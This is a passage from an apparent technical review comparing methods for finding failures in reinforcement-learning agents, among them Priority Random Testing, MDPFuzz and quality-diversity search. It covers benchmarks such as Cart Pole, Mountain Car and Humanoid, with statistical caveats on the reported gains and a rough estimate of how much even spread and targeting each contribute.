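Quality-diversity search's lead is smaller than its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. This weakens the main example of guidance becoming more useful on a complex task. G-Model's lead is slightly smaller but much more reliable. MDPFuzz is probably better than random testing here, but five runs are too few to be sure.

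Its lead on BipedalWalker is much more certain, at about eight standard errors. On Mountain Car, its lead of 130 crashes is only about one and a half standard errors, so the two methods are practically tied.

The study's statistical tests don't resolve the uncertainty about CARLA. Kang and colleagues compare methods with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.0625 with five pairs of runs. The results they report as significant at the 0.05 level must therefore combine runs from different tasks, and the clear result on BipedalWalker may account for much of that significance.

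### Even spread and difficulty

A tester can also improve on random testing without any feedback from the agent. Lin and colleagues do this with Priority Random Testing (June 2026), which chooses starting configurations by where earlier tests lie and by where the task looks hardest. To place a new test, it does the following:

1. In each dimension, it finds the largest gap between the values already tested.
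2. It picks the dimension with the largest gap and places the new test's value there.
3. It sets aside all earlier tests except those close to that value.
4. It repeats the procedure for the remaining dimensions, using only those nearby tests.

The method tends to place tests at the edges of each range, because a test there has a neighbour on only one side. In the earlier one-dimensional example, it therefore placed a test at 1 before one at 0.5.

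This preference suits tasks whose hardest starts are at the edges of their ranges, such as Cart Pole with the pole tilted and moving, or Lunar Lander with a strong initial push. In Mountain Car, Lin and colleagues expected the hardest start to be at rest in the valley, so they rearranged each range to map its edges to the middle.

They measured how many tests each method needed to find its first failure, averaged over 20 repetitions. All the agents failed in fewer than 0.5 per cent of random tests:

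| Method | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority Random Testing | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| Quality-diversity search | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |

Priority Random Testing needed 58 to 87 per cent fewer tests than random testing, and the savings in time were about the same because choosing a test takes little computation. The saving on Humanoid may be overstated. At a failure rate of 0.112 per cent, random testing should need 893 tests on average, so the 1,261 it took was somewhat unlucky. Measured against 893, the saving on Humanoid is 41 per cent, while the savings on the other three tasks remain at 75 per cent or more after the same correction.

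The results for MDPFuzz depend on whether the reward is informative. In Cart Pole, where all passing tests earn the same reward, MDPFuzz had little except coverage to guide it and needed nearly five times as many tests as random testing. In Mountain Car, where tests near the failures earn low rewards, it needed only 96 tests.

That success is less impressive than it looks, because the 96 tests don't include the 2,000 passing tests that MDPFuzz received as its initial pool. At this agent's failure rate, a tester running 2,000 random tests to build that pool would have a 67 per cent chance of finding a failure before MDPFuzz began.

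On Humanoid, computing coverage took 553 seconds per test, so preparing the pool would have taken more than 12 days. Lin and colleagues turned the coverage rule off. A random Humanoid test takes about 0.31 seconds, so random testing could run about 1,800 tests in the time MDPFuzz with coverage would take to run one. Random testing has a failure rate of 0.112 per cent, so it would find more failures per hour even if every MDPFuzz test failed.

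### Separating spread from difficulty

Lin and colleagues didn't test even spread and difficulty separately, but a simple calculation gives a rough estimate of how much each contributes. Suppose the configuration space is divided into 1/*p* equal blocks, each taking up a share *p* of the space, and the agent fails in only one of them, but the tester doesn't know which. Random testing needs 1/*p* tests on average to find the failing block. A perfectly even method that tries each block once needs about half as many, because on average it finds the failing block halfway through.

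Under these assumptions, spreading tests evenly can by itself save no more than about half of them. The savings of 75 per cent or more on three of the tasks must therefore come largely from concentrating tests where failures are more likely. Lin and colleagues measured how evenly each method spread 10,000 tests. In Humanoid's 47 dimensions, their method was barely more even than random testing (14.95 against 14.69, with a standard deviation of 0.36). Any savings there probably also came from where it tested, because it favoured extreme starting poses.

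The method relies on a person guessing the hard cases, which also limits how far it can replace coverage. A wrong guess wastes tests. In Mountain Car, the failures lay near position −0.3 instead of the expected −0.5, and Lin and colleagues attribute the method's weaker result there to this mismatch. Failures scattered outside the expected region are even harder to find, because only the evenly spread tests can reach them.

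The comparison also depends on the measure used. Methods that search widely tend to do better on time to the first failure, while those that keep working near a known weakness tend to do better on the total number of failures. Lin and colleagues found that quality-diversity search was often slow to find its first failure but collected many after that. A developer checking a nearly finished agent may care most about the first failure, while a developer collecting examples for retraining needs many.

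Mazouni and colleagues' design could also be used to test guidance by neuron coverage. A researcher could take the fuzzer without coverage, create a second version that also retains any start that activates a new neuron or pattern, and compare the two, first on the same number of tests and then in the same amount of time.
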